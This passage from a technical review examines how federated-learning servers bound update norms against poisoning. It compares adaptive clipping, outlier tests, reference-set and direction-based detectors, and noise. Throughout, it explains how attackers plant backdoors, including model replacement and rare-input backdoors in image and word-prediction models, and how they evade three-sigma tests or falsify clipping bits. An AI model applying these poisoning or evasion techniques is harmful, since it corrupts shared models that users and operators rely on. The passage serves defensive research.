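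Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the norms of individual updates, so Lycklama and colleagues let clients report them. The server doesn't need to verify these reports, because a false report moves the median of the reported norms no further than a real update of the same norm would.

### A quantile tracked over many rounds

Andrew and colleagues ask even less of each client. It sends one bit along with its update: 1 if the norm was within the current limit, 0 if it was longer. Let $b_t$ be the share of ones in round $t$, and $\gamma$ the share of updates that the server wants to leave unclipped. The server then adjusts the limit by

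$$B_{t+1} = B_t\, e^{-0.2\,(b_t-\gamma)} .$$

The limit falls when too many updates fit within it and rises when too few do. It settles where a share $\gamma$ of the update norms lies below it, so $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the median norm. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit drops by about 6% in a round where 80% of the updates fit and rises by 10.5% in a round where none do. It can therefore grow tenfold in about 25 rounds, and Andrew and colleagues start it low, at 0.1, and let it rise.

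The method was developed for privacy, where the server adds noise in proportion to the limit, so a needlessly high limit can ruin the model. The bits also reveal a little about clients, so the server adds noise to the sum of the bits. With the recommended amount, this noise changes the limit by more than 2% in about one round in twenty.

In tests without attackers, Andrew and colleagues found that clipping to the tracked median did about as well on five of the six tasks as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight. The exception was a logistic regression on Stack Overflow data, which needed unusually aggressive clipping and scored 51.5 with the tracked median and 56.1 with the best fixed limit.

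Google has used the method for the language models in its Gboard keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that the estimated median levelled off during training, and that a fixed limit of 5 could then replace it. One run for German next-word prediction with a tracked limit failed, making no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Google's engineers still find the method useful for choosing a fixed limit. A fixed limit is reasonable where norms level off, but where they keep shrinking it again becomes too loose as training goes on.

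A malicious client can lie about its bit. If a share $\varphi$ of clients always sends 0, the limit settles at the quantile $\gamma/(1-\varphi)$ of honest norms. For $\gamma = 0.5$ this is the same shift as for the median of a single round. A high target is much more vulnerable. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the server clips only the longest 10% of updates. If 20% of clients always send 0, $b_t$ can never exceed 0.8, so the limit rises by at least 2% in every round and at least doubles every 35 rounds. In general, the limit grows without bound once the malicious share exceeds $1-\gamma$.

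One advantage of tracking over the median of a single round is that an attacker who happens to hold a majority in one small round gains little. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit can't rise by more than about 10% at a time, apart from the small effect of the noise.

### An update the server computes itself

A server with a reference set can train on it from the current shared model, as a client would, and accept updates with norms up to some multiple of its own update's norm. This limit shrinks as honest updates do. The server doesn't use the norms of clients' updates to set it, so malicious clients can shift it only indirectly, by changing the shared model the server starts from or by getting their own data into the reference set.

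The multiple has to allow for differences in how long the client and server train. The client with 600 examples in the earlier illustration takes 300 steps, but a server with 100 reference examples and the same settings takes only 50. If all steps were equally long, the client's update would be six times as long as the server's if the steps pointed the same way, and about 2.4 times as long if they were at right angles to one another. The server therefore has to match the number of steps or choose a multiple large enough to cover the difference, which would also let an attacker send a larger poisoned update.

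The best-known defence with a reference set is FLTrust, which scores clients by how similar their updates are to the server's. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) points out that FLTrust adds a training pass on the server in every round and depends on the quality of the trusted data. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that collecting a clean dataset on the server contradicts the purpose of federated learning. These objections apply equally to a reference set used only to set a norm bound.

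### Testing whether a norm is unusual

Suppose ten clients submit updates with norms 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 20. The update with norm 20 is an attempt at model replacement, and the one with norm 1.6 comes from an honest client with unusual data.

A common outlier rule rejects any update whose norm is more than three standard deviations above the mean. These norms have a mean of 3.0 and a sample standard deviation of about 6.0, so the attacker's update of norm 20 is 17/6.0, or about 2.8, standard deviations above the mean. It passes because it has inflated both the mean and the standard deviation.

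Making the update longer doesn't help the server. Suppose $n-1$ clients have the same norm and one client's norm is larger by $x$. The mean then lies $x/n$ above the common norm and the sample standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$, so the outlier scores

$$\frac{x - x/n}{x/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

whatever $x$ is. Any variation among the other clients lowers the score further. With ten clients the maximum is $9/\sqrt{10}$, about 2.85, so a three-sigma test can't reject anyone. It needs at least 11 clients.

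Larger rounds don't solve the problem either if several clients attack together. When a share $\varphi$ of the clients submits updates with the same enormous norm, each of those norms is at most $\sqrt{(1-\varphi)/\varphi}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3 when $\varphi$ is 10%. The same limit applies to any other quantity the server might measure. *FedNIA* (2025), for instance, also sets its threshold at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, but applies it to a neural network's error in reconstructing each client model's activations.

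Grubbs's test, a classical test for a single outlier, uses the same score but compares it with a threshold that depends on the number of values. For ten values and a 5% error rate the threshold is about 2.18, so the test does reject the update of norm 20. *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* applies the test to client models. But if two of the ten clients submit updates of norm 20, neither update can score more than 1.9 and both pass, an effect statisticians call masking.

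The median absolute deviation (MAD) is much harder to inflate. To calculate it, the server finds each norm's distance from the median norm, then takes the median of those distances. In the example, the median norm is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.15. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 0.22 and puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of normally distributed data. The update of norm 20 is 85 times this scaled value above the median, and the update of norm 1.6 is 2.2 times above it. With a cut-off of 3, the server rejects the first update and keeps the second.

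Another robust rule uses quartiles. The server rejects any update whose norm exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The table compares these rules on the ten norms.

| Rule | Longest norm it accepts | Update of norm 20 | Update of norm 1.6 | Malicious share that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 20.9 | Kept | Kept | 10% |
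| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 1.77 | Rejected | Kept | 50% |
| Median + 2 scaled MADs | 1.54 | Rejected | Rejected | 50% |
| Upper quartile + 1.5 interquartile ranges | 1.75 | Rejected | Kept | 25% |
| 1.5 × median | 1.65 | Rejected | Kept | 50% |

The quartile rule fails with fewer attackers than the median rules do, because once more than a quarter of the clients submit enormous updates, the upper quartile is the norm of one of those updates.

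The second column also shows that an outlier test is a norm bound with a changing limit. An attacker who can guess the honest norms can submit an update of norm 1.7, which both the quartile rule and the three-MAD rule accept.

Papers use different cut-offs, and the choice determines whether the server keeps the honest client with norm 1.6. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses 2 scaled MADs, though on data labels instead of norms. Mahdavi and colleagues divide by the MAD without scaling it, so the norm of 1.6 would score 3.3 instead of 2.2. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), which tests a different signal, sets the cut-off from training runs without attackers, so that only a chosen share of honest scores exceeds it. It also switches to the standard deviation when the MAD is zero.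 This would be useful for norms too, because if most clients clip their own updates to the same limit, most norms are identical and the MAD is zero.

An unusual client is not necessarily malicious. In *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) applied a MAD score to a measure of how each client's training changed the model's internal activations. The one client in ten that stood out clearly was an honest participant whose images the researchers had corrupted, for example with noise, rotation or blur.

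### Percentiles, clusters and histories

A percentile cut discards a fixed share of the updates, such as the 10% with the largest norms. It discards updates even when nobody is attacking, and it lets some poisoned updates through when there are more of them than it discards.

In *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) reduce false alarms by repeating the test. They measure the average Euclidean distance from each client's model to the others after the second round of training. They then restart training several times and flag a client only if its distance is in the top tenth at least four times. A client with all its labels flipped was in the top tenth in all five runs, and one with corrupted data was there in four. No client with merely skewed data was there in more than two.

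They chose the second round because the differences shrink in later rounds, as averaging makes the clients' models more alike. That makes the method poorly suited to defending against model replacement, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longest when the attacker planted them late in training.

Clustering splits the clients into two groups and treats one as malicious. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) tests this against its own untargeted attack. The server fits a mixture of two normal distributions to a feature of each client's update, such as its magnitude, then removes one group and retrains the model without it. The researchers were still able to adapt their attack to break this kind of detection. When nobody attacks, clustering would still split the nine honest norms in the example into two groups, perhaps with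 the client at 1.6 on its own, and the server would need some further reason to keep both.

A server that receives updates from the same clients in every round can also compare each client with its own past. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for factories that train a model together in *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT*. They calculate how far a client's norm is from the round's median and how much it has changed since the client's previous update, both as proportions, and keep the larger figure. The comparison with the median catches a client that lengthens its updates by 10% per round, whose change never exceeds 0.1 although its norm grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. But because only the larger figure counts, consistency doesn't help an honest client whose updates have always been long.

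Yin and colleagues combine this figure with a score for direction, which they weight somewhat more heavily because norms fluctuate naturally between factories. They then apply the quartile rule, let the clients vote on whom to keep, and clip the remaining updates. They expect the quartile rule to work as long as malicious clients are in the minority, and they test it with up to 40% malicious clients, but the table shows that such a rule can fail once 25% are malicious. Their threat model covers only untargeted attacks. Histories are also of little use when the clients are phones. If the server picks 100 of 80,000 clients per round, each one takes part about once every 800 rounds, and the typical norm changes in between.

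### Recent detectors and the part the norm plays in them

Most recent detectors use the norm as one signal among several. Mahdavi and colleagues summarise each update in a short list of statistics called a fingerprint. It contains the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries), the L-infinity norm, each layer's share of the total norm, and measures of how the entries are distributed. The server takes the median of each statistic, measures how far each client's fingerprint is from these medians, and uses a MAD rule to reject clients whose distance is unusual.

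The tests of the method used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. On handwritten digits, when the malicious clients multiplied their updates by five, the model reached 96.9% accuracy with the method and 96.4% with a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging. In the three experiments with vision transformers, a newer type of image model, the trimmed mean did slightly better on average across the attacks.

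The norms probably have a large influence on this detector's decisions. In the published algorithm, the server adds up squared differences between statistics without first putting them on a common scale, so the largest statistics tend to contribute most to the sum. For an update with 44,426 entries of equal size, the L1 norm is 211 times the L2 norm, while the layer shares never exceed 1. But flipping the sign of every entry doesn't change the three norms, the layer shares or most of the other statistics, so the detector should have difficulty catching a sign-flipping attack that keeps the update's original length.

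Mahdavi and colleagues' additional tests all use sign flipping, and the results are hard to interpret. Detection precision stays at about 0.80 whether the cut-off is 2.5 or 10. Precision normally means the share of rejected clients that are malicious, and it would be strange for that share to stay the same when the cut-off quadruples. 0.80 is also the share of honest clients in the experiment. Accuracy in these runs starts at 67.8%, but it is 95.3% in the main comparison with the same attack, dataset and number of clients.

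They also built an attacker that knew how the detector worked and kept its L2 norm equal to an honest client's. It could match the honest fingerprint only by giving up most of its effect in the harmful direction, so statistics other than the norm did help here. They list backdoors and model replacement as attacks still to test.

FAROS, the method of Hu and colleagues, discards length altogether when it looks for attackers. The server normalises the updates, exaggerates their largest entries and keeps the clients whose direction is closest to that of a core group. The comparison is still informative about norms, because one of the rival defences was clipping with added noise. The figures are attack success rates, with 20 of 200 clients in each round:

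| Dataset and attack | No defence | Clipping with noise | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 65.2% | 19.1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker trains to stay close to the shared model | 13.9% | 24.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs with a limit on distance | 63.7% | 15.8% | 2.7% |
| EMNIST digits, model replacement | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| EMNIST digits, attacker trains to stay close to the shared model | 53.2% | 51.5% | 2.2% |
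| EMNIST digits, rare inputs with a limit on distance | 88.4% | 85.0% | 3.8% |

Clipping with noise greatly weakened model replacement, which depends on the length of the update, but on digits it did almost nothing against the other two attacks. On CIFAR-10 it weakened the attack on rare inputs, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2% to 72.1%. The FAROS column may contain errors, since the paper's text gives 4.7% and 5.8% for the attack on rare inputs, while its table gives 2.7% and 3.8%.

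Neither paper measures what the norm contributes alone. Mahdavi and colleagues vary the number of clients, the cut-off and the heterogeneity, and Hu and colleagues remove each of their method's two components in turn. A gap in the design of FAROS comes closest to showing the norm's contribution. After choosing which clients to trust, the server averages their original updates at full length, so an attacker that passes the direction test can submit an update of any length. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* identifies the same weakness in its own filter, so it clips updates at the median norm.

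## Which attacks does a norm bound stop, and which pass inside it?

An attacker who knows or guesses the limit can always submit an update that fits within it, so a norm bound's usefulness depends on how much harm updates within the limit can do. The first two papers to test this in detail reached different results. Sun and colleagues (2019) stopped a backdoor by clipping, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) got backdoors past the same defence in *Attack of the Tails*. Lycklama and colleagues later found that both results hold, because the two attackers had targeted different kinds of input.

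### A backdoor that clipping stopped

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, 30 of the 3,383 writers took part in each round, each with about 100 digit images. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones and everyone else's sevens correctly. Most tests targeted 30 writers, or about 300 images. Every round included one malicious client, the average number expected if the attacker controls 3.3% of the users, or about 112 people. The attacker knew the norm bound and kept its updates within it.

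A limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly changed main-task accuracy, but with a limit of 5 the attack succeeded unless the server also added a little noise. In most rounds 90% of honest norms were below 2, so there was only a narrow margin between a limit that was tight enough (1.5 times that value) and one that was too loose (2.5 times).

Sun and colleagues also tested a norm limit of 10, which is too loose to stop the attack by itself, to see what else weakens it. The attack was weaker when it had to cover 50 writers instead of 10. A model of fixed size has less room for a larger backdoor, and more of the honest clients' correctly labelled examples work against it. The attack was also weaker when the malicious client took part once every ten rounds instead of every round.

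They did not claim to have tested the strongest attack that fits within a limit, and they wrote that an attacker that can act in several rounds might have better strategies.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues targeted inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely appear in anyone's data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label Southwest Airlines planes, which are absent from the dataset, as trucks. On digits, the attacker wanted the model to read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The other backdoors made models classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, finish sentences about Athens with an unflattering word, and mislabel people in certain traditional costumes.

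In tests of the defences on CIFAR-10, digits and tweets, an attacker that kept its updates within the norm limit still planted its backdoor. The attacker took part once every ten rounds, and the server clipped updates at a norm of 2 for the two image tasks and 1.5 for the tweets.

An attacker that only mislabelled its data also got past clipping, even though its updates often exceeded the norm bound. Wang and colleagues suggest that clipping left part of the backdoor in each update, and that these parts added up over many rounds.

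A loose limit is probably not the explanation. On digits, Wang and colleagues clipped at 2, tighter than the 3 that had worked for Sun and colleagues with the same number of clients. But the two groups used different networks, so the norms are not strictly comparable.

The bigger difference was in the honest clients' data. In the 2019 tests, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, but in the main 2020 tests they held none of the targeted inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of those inputs with the right labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them, so a backdoor can survive some correction.

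Wang and colleagues also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in a hundred, and in separate tests gave it control of 0.5% to 5% of all clients. Rarer participation slowed the attack, but the attacker could still plant the backdoor if training went on long enough.

Model size, which Sun and colleagues had raised as an open question, also mattered. Wider image networks and larger language models were easier to backdoor. Smaller models resisted the backdoor better, but using one as a defence means accepting worse performance on the main task.

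### Common and rare inputs under the same limit

Lycklama and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor in the same experiments. The common inputs were sevens from 30 of the writers in the digit dataset and green cars from CIFAR-10. The rare inputs were the Southwest planes and European-style sevens with a bar through the middle. Each round had 30 clients on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. Training started from models already 88% accurate on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, so honest updates had begun to settle.

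Without a norm bound, one malicious client could plant a backdoor on common inputs in a single round by enlarging its update, as in model replacement. Bounds of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped this. Three attackers that adapted to the bound in different ways also failed.

A client that attacked in every round was harder to stop. Without a norm limit, it kept the backdoor's success rate on common inputs above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. The limits described earlier, 1 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10, also stopped this attack. On digits, a limit of 4 blocked a single-round attack, but stopping the sustained attack required a lower limit.

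They then compared common and rare inputs with the limit at 1.5 times the median norm:

| Attack by one client | Backdoor on common inputs | Backdoor on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no limit | Succeeds, but is almost gone a few rounds later | Succeeds, and on digits lasts at least 200 rounds |
| One round, with the limit | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with the limit | Stays below 10% success | Reaches 50% success after about 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

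The limit fails only in the last row, and only for rare inputs. The first row suggests that this is because few or no honest clients hold those inputs, so their training does little to remove the backdoor. Honest clients do hold plenty of ordinary sevens and green cars, so their updates quickly correct a model that misclassifies them.

How far an attacker can move the model under a norm bound depends on how quickly honest clients undo the changes. On digits, the limit was never higher than 0.86, so one of 30 clients could move the model by at most 0.029 per round. If honest clients undo half of the accumulated displacement each round, it levels off at about 0.06, however long the attack continues. If they undo only 1% per round, it reaches about 1.5 after 75 rounds and is still growing. These two rates are illustrative, but they differ by about as much as the rates for a backdoor that fades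 in a few rounds and one that lasts for 200.

The limit also protected common inputs less well when each round had more malicious clients. An attacker with many clients hardly needs to enlarge its updates. Lycklama and colleagues repeated the test with clients that mislabelled their data but otherwise trained normally. These clients achieved at least 60% of the success rate of clients that crafted their own updates.

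With rare inputs, mislabelled data alone achieved at least half the success rate of the stronger attack. A good norm bound therefore removes much of the advantage of controlling the client's software, but it does much less against a client that follows the training procedure on mislabelled data.

### Why models learn rare cases from so few examples

Lycklama and colleagues attribute the failure on rare inputs to how models learn. Large image or text datasets contain a few big groups of similar examples and a long tail of small ones, such as cars photographed from odd angles. A model can learn a big group from what its members have in common, but to get a tiny group right, it may have to memorise the few examples it sees. Lycklama and colleagues draw on theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued that a model needs such memorisation to be accurate when much of the data is in the tail.

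An attacker can exploit the model's ability to learn from unusual honest data. A client that repeatedly submits updates trained on barred sevens labelled "1" looks much like an honest client with unusual handwriting, except that its label is wrong. The server can't detect the wrong label because it sees neither the images nor the labels. According to Lycklama and colleagues, a norm bound cannot block such an attack without also hurting the model's ability to learn from unusual honest data.

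Their best evidence comes from images of random noise. Noise has no pattern for a model to generalise from, so the model can only memorise it. With the norm bound in place, a client that attacked in every round took fewer than 100 rounds to make the model classify almost all the noise images as the attacker wanted. This shows that memorisation can pass the bound, but not whether every limit tight enough to block rare backdoors also blocks honest rare examples. Testing that would require lowering the limit step by step and measuring how well the model still learns each.

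Adding a small pattern of pixels to the common inputs raised the success rate under the same limit by more than 85 percentage points on digits and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients had ordinary sevens but none with that pattern, so their data could not correct the model. Many papers on backdoors use such artificial patterns. A norm bound can therefore fail against a backdoor on ordinary pictures if the attacker can alter the pictures when the model is in use.

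Wang and colleagues offer a geometric argument that points the same way. One layer of a neural network multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights. Suppose the attacker adds a matrix $D$ to these weights. It wants the layer's output to change by a vector $v$ when the layer receives the targeted input $x'$, and to stay the same for an ordinary input $x$. So $Dx' = v$ and $Dx = 0$, which gives $D(x'-x)=v$. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than the matrix's own norm, and therefore

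$$\|D\| \ge \frac{\|v\|}{\|x'-x\|} .$$

If $v$ has norm 1 and the targeted input is 0.5 away from an ordinary one, the change to the weights must have a norm of at least 2. If the distance is 5, the minimum drops to 0.2. These distances are between the vectors that reach the layer, so two pictures that look alike to a person may still be far apart. The Euclidean norm of the whole update is at least as large as the matrix norm of the weight change, so the minimum applies to the update as well.

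The inequality only gives a minimum, and an attacker might need a much larger change in practice. Wang and colleagues also prove that a sufficient change exists with norm at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of targeted inputs. $\varepsilon$ is how much someone would have to alter those inputs to fool the original model, and $\rho$ measures how distinct all the inputs are from one another at that layer. The bound grows with the number of targeted inputs, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that it is harder to target more writers. But the proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are ordinary and targeted inputs together. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be a layer with more than 50,000 units. The theorem helps explain why distance matters, but it doesn't tell a server where to set its limit.

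The word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues supports the same idea for text. Backdoors with a rare trigger and a common ending needed the smallest updates, because a rare trigger has little existing behaviour to overwrite and the model is already likely to predict a common ending. A norm limit of 50 would leave their smallest malicious update, of norm 27, unchanged and scale down the largest, of norm 90, by almost half.

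### Untargeted attacks are easier to stop

An untargeted attack has to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, which nearly all honest clients train on. If the explanation above is right, a norm bound should work well against this kind of attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this by splitting the handwritten characters of FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, the Purchase records among 5,000 and CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and picking 25 to 50 clients per round. The attacker knew the norm bound and submitted updates exactly at it, in a direction chosen to raise the model's error. With up to 1% of clients malicious, attacks on a clipped average lowered accuracy by less than one point on all three datasets. Attackers who could only tamper with data needed about 10% of the clients to lower accuracy substantially.

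Small effects can still add up. In one test, 0.1% of clients attacked over 5,000 rounds, and the accuracy of the model trained with clipping fell by almost five points. The trimmed mean and multi-Krum (which averages the updates closest to the rest) take more computation than clipping but were unaffected.

Clipping takes far less computation than multi-Krum because the server only has to measure one norm per client. With 5,000 clients in a round, multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the clipped and plain averages both reached 86.6% accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect large phone-based systems from untargeted attacks.

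The benefit of clipping there is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for the damage to an undefended model. In the summary of results, 0.01% of clients lower accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, the figure given earlier, but in the detailed results the same share lowers it by only about two. If the smaller figure is right, plain averaging is already fairly safe and a norm bound would add little protection.

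Lycklama and colleagues instead kept the number of attackers fixed and loosened the limit. Over 500 rounds, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy by less than 6 points as long as the limit was below 10 on digits or 20 on CIFAR-10. When they set the limit as a multiple of the median norm, untargeted attacks began to work at about 30 times the median, while backdoors on common inputs already worked well at 15 times. A limit low enough to stop those backdoors will therefore usually stop untargeted attacks as well.

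### How many clients can an attacker control, and how often do they take part?

A norm bound still doesn't stop an attacker who sustains a backdoor on rare inputs over many rounds. Lycklama and colleagues think this matters little in large systems, because they estimate that an attacker would need more than 1% of all clients to take part in round after round, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. They consider it important to stop attacks that need only one round, since there is a good chance that the server will pick one of the attacker's clients at least once.

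Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% appeared earlier, also argue that an attacker who breaks into a large number of phones would probably earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud than by poisoning updates. Poisoning would require a skilled team to keep the attacker's software in step with an app that changes often. Someone who controls a double-digit share of the phones, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server too, and no rule for combining updates helps against that.

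These arguments are persuasive for attacks that require control of the client's software. They are weaker for attacks on rare inputs, which can succeed with mislabelled data alone. The relevant upper limit on compromised clients is then 0.1%, ten times the limit for attacks that require control of the software.

If a share $s$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks clients at random, malicious clients make up a share $s$ of each round on average. Over $T$ rounds they can push the model by roughly $TsB$ on average, where $B$ is the norm bound. The number of clients per round does not affect this estimate, because a larger round contains more malicious clients but gives each of them less weight. This agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to attacks on the defended averages.

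In the digit experiment, the backdoor reached 50% success after 75 rounds with one malicious client in 30, so $Ts$ was 2.5. At the same $Ts$, an attacker with 0.1% of clients would need 2,500 rounds, and one with 0.01% would need 25,000. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 500 rounds with one malicious client in 40, so the same two attackers would need 12,500 and 125,000 rounds.

These estimates favour the attacker, since they assume the backdoor doesn't fade between its appearances. Still, 2,500 rounds is not unrealistic, as Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 rounds in one test, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues for 10,000. The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't settle the question, because the smallest share of clients they tested was 0.5%, five times the realistic ceiling for data poisoning.

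When organisations train a model together, the argument that an attacker's share is small fails, because there are few members and all of them take part in every round. One malicious member out of 30 was enough to plant the rare backdoor on digits in 75 rounds. In a group of six, like the medical centres in Malkani's study, one member makes up 17% of every round. That is well above the 6.6% at which a norm bound still stopped the backdoor on common digits in tests by Lycklama and colleagues, but below the 26.7% at which it clearly failed.

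Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that contracts and professional maintenance make update poisoning unlikely here. They therefore tested only data poisoning in this setting, with 50 organisations that each collect data from many users. The malicious users had no effect, even with plain averaging.

That test covered untargeted attacks, while the results on rare inputs concern backdoors. A contract doesn't stop a user or an employee from adding mislabelled examples to a hospital's data. Organisations can inspect their own data, which a phone-based system can't do centrally, but an unusual example with a wrong label may be hard to spot. The case for relying on a norm bound alone is much weaker for organisations than for phones.

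### How clipping compares with other defences

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar and colleagues used few malicious clients, which left the effect of larger groups unclear. This is partly unfair, since the earlier study included some tests with 10% malicious clients. But the benchmark covers far more combinations of attack and defence. All its clients take part in every round, which makes it closer to training among organisations than among phones.

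The benchmark uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with similar and heterogeneous clients, and with clients that took a single training step or trained for longer between reports. The table gives averages over these settings for clipping and some rival defences. The first two columns of figures show main-task accuracy under eight untargeted attacks, where higher is better. The last column shows the attack success rate over seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, where lower is better.

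| Defence | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Clipping at a preset limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| Median of each parameter | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| *FLAME* | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

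Against untargeted attacks, clipping ranked third of 17 defences on MNIST and seventh of the 16 that ran on CIFAR-10. It did especially well when clients were heterogeneous, where only FLTrust, which needs a reference set, was clearly better. Against targeted attacks on MNIST, clipping ranked fifteenth of 17 and was barely better than no defence.

This result is much worse than Lycklama and colleagues' result on common inputs, and the choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Several of the seven attacks use artificial triggers, which turn ordinary pictures into rare ones. The simplest adds a trigger to some of the attacker's training images and does not change the training procedure. Averaged over all the defences, it succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Model replacement succeeded 58% and 57% of the time, and it also reduced main-task accuracy more,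 which would make it easier to notice.

The average over seven attacks also doesn't show how well clipping worked against each one. It may have worked well against model replacement and badly against the rest. Hu and colleagues found such a split in the digit results described earlier, where clipping and noise were effective against model replacement but not against an attack on rare inputs.

*FLAME* shows that clipping can still be useful as one part of a defence. It first discards updates that point in unusual directions, then clips the others at the median norm and adds noise. The attack success rate was 22.2%, far below the rate with clipping alone, though the improvement can't be credited to any one step.

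The number of malicious updates has a large effect on the outcome, which complicates all such comparisons. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, measured this effect for distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. Earlier papers had reported that splitting the trigger made the attack stronger, but they had compared several attackers, each with one piece, to a single attacker with the whole trigger.

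Lian, Zeng and Wang gave the whole trigger to as many attackers as a split-trigger attack uses, and found that the extra attackers explained most of the split-trigger attack's advantage. In their main tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round and the malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Once they had tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger had a much smaller effect and sometimes lowered the success rate.

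In another version of the test, the attackers sent enlarged updates one after another. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the backdoor planted by four attackers had a success rate 22.8 points higher than one planted by a single attacker that acted once. When a single attacker acted four times, its backdoor's success rate was within 6.1 points of the four attackers' rate. The server did not clip in this test, but the result fits the influence bound, which depends on how many malicious updates the server averages, not on who sent them.

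Lian, Zeng and Wang examined fifteen papers that use the distributed backdoor to test an attack or a defence. Four don't report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight don't specify whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server picked them. The second omission matters because a defence that seems strong when attackers are picked at random may fail when they take part in every round.

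*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image and language models, provides standard datasets, attackers and measures. According to Lian, Zeng and Wang, its results suggest that the distributed backdoor weakens under random selection because the attackers no longer take part together. Random selection also helps a norm bound, because the bound limits the size of each malicious update and random selection limits how many arrive in the same round.

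## What do added noise and tests of direction contribute?

A small change in a well-chosen direction can get past clipping, as happened with the backdoors on rare inputs. *FLAME* adds two further steps because a backdoored update can differ from honest ones in length, in direction or hardly at all. Clipping scales down an enlarged update, and the server can filter out an update of normal length that points away from the honest ones. A carefully trained update may get past both defences, so *FLAME* also adds random noise, which can blur the precise change that a backdoor needs.

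### How noise limits what one client can cause

After clipping, one of $m$ clients can move the average by at most $B/m$. If the server then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter, the noise also has standard deviation $\sigma$ along any single direction, including the attacker's. When $\sigma$ is about as large as $B/m$, nobody can reliably tell from one round's result whether a particular client took part, because noise alone could easily have caused the same shift.

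Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee about the whole training run. At the level of clients, it requires that for any set $O$ of possible final models,

$$P(\text{model in } O \text{ with the client}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model in } O \text{ without the client}) + \delta ,$$

and the same with the two cases swapped. Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance such as 0.00001, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter guarantee. Privacy researchers use the inequality to limit what a model reveals about a client, but $O$ can just as well be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. If training without the attacker would produce such a model 1% of the time, one malicious client can raise this to at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and to 20% when $\varepsilon$ is 3. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the factor is about 3,000 and the bound is useless. (*CRFL* uses noise for a different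 guarantee, about individual predictions.)

The guarantee weakens quickly when attackers work together. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the factor for $k$ training records as $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the same rule applies to $k$ clients. With $\varepsilon = 3$, two malicious clients raise the factor to about 400. Even with a very strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, fifty raise it to about 150.

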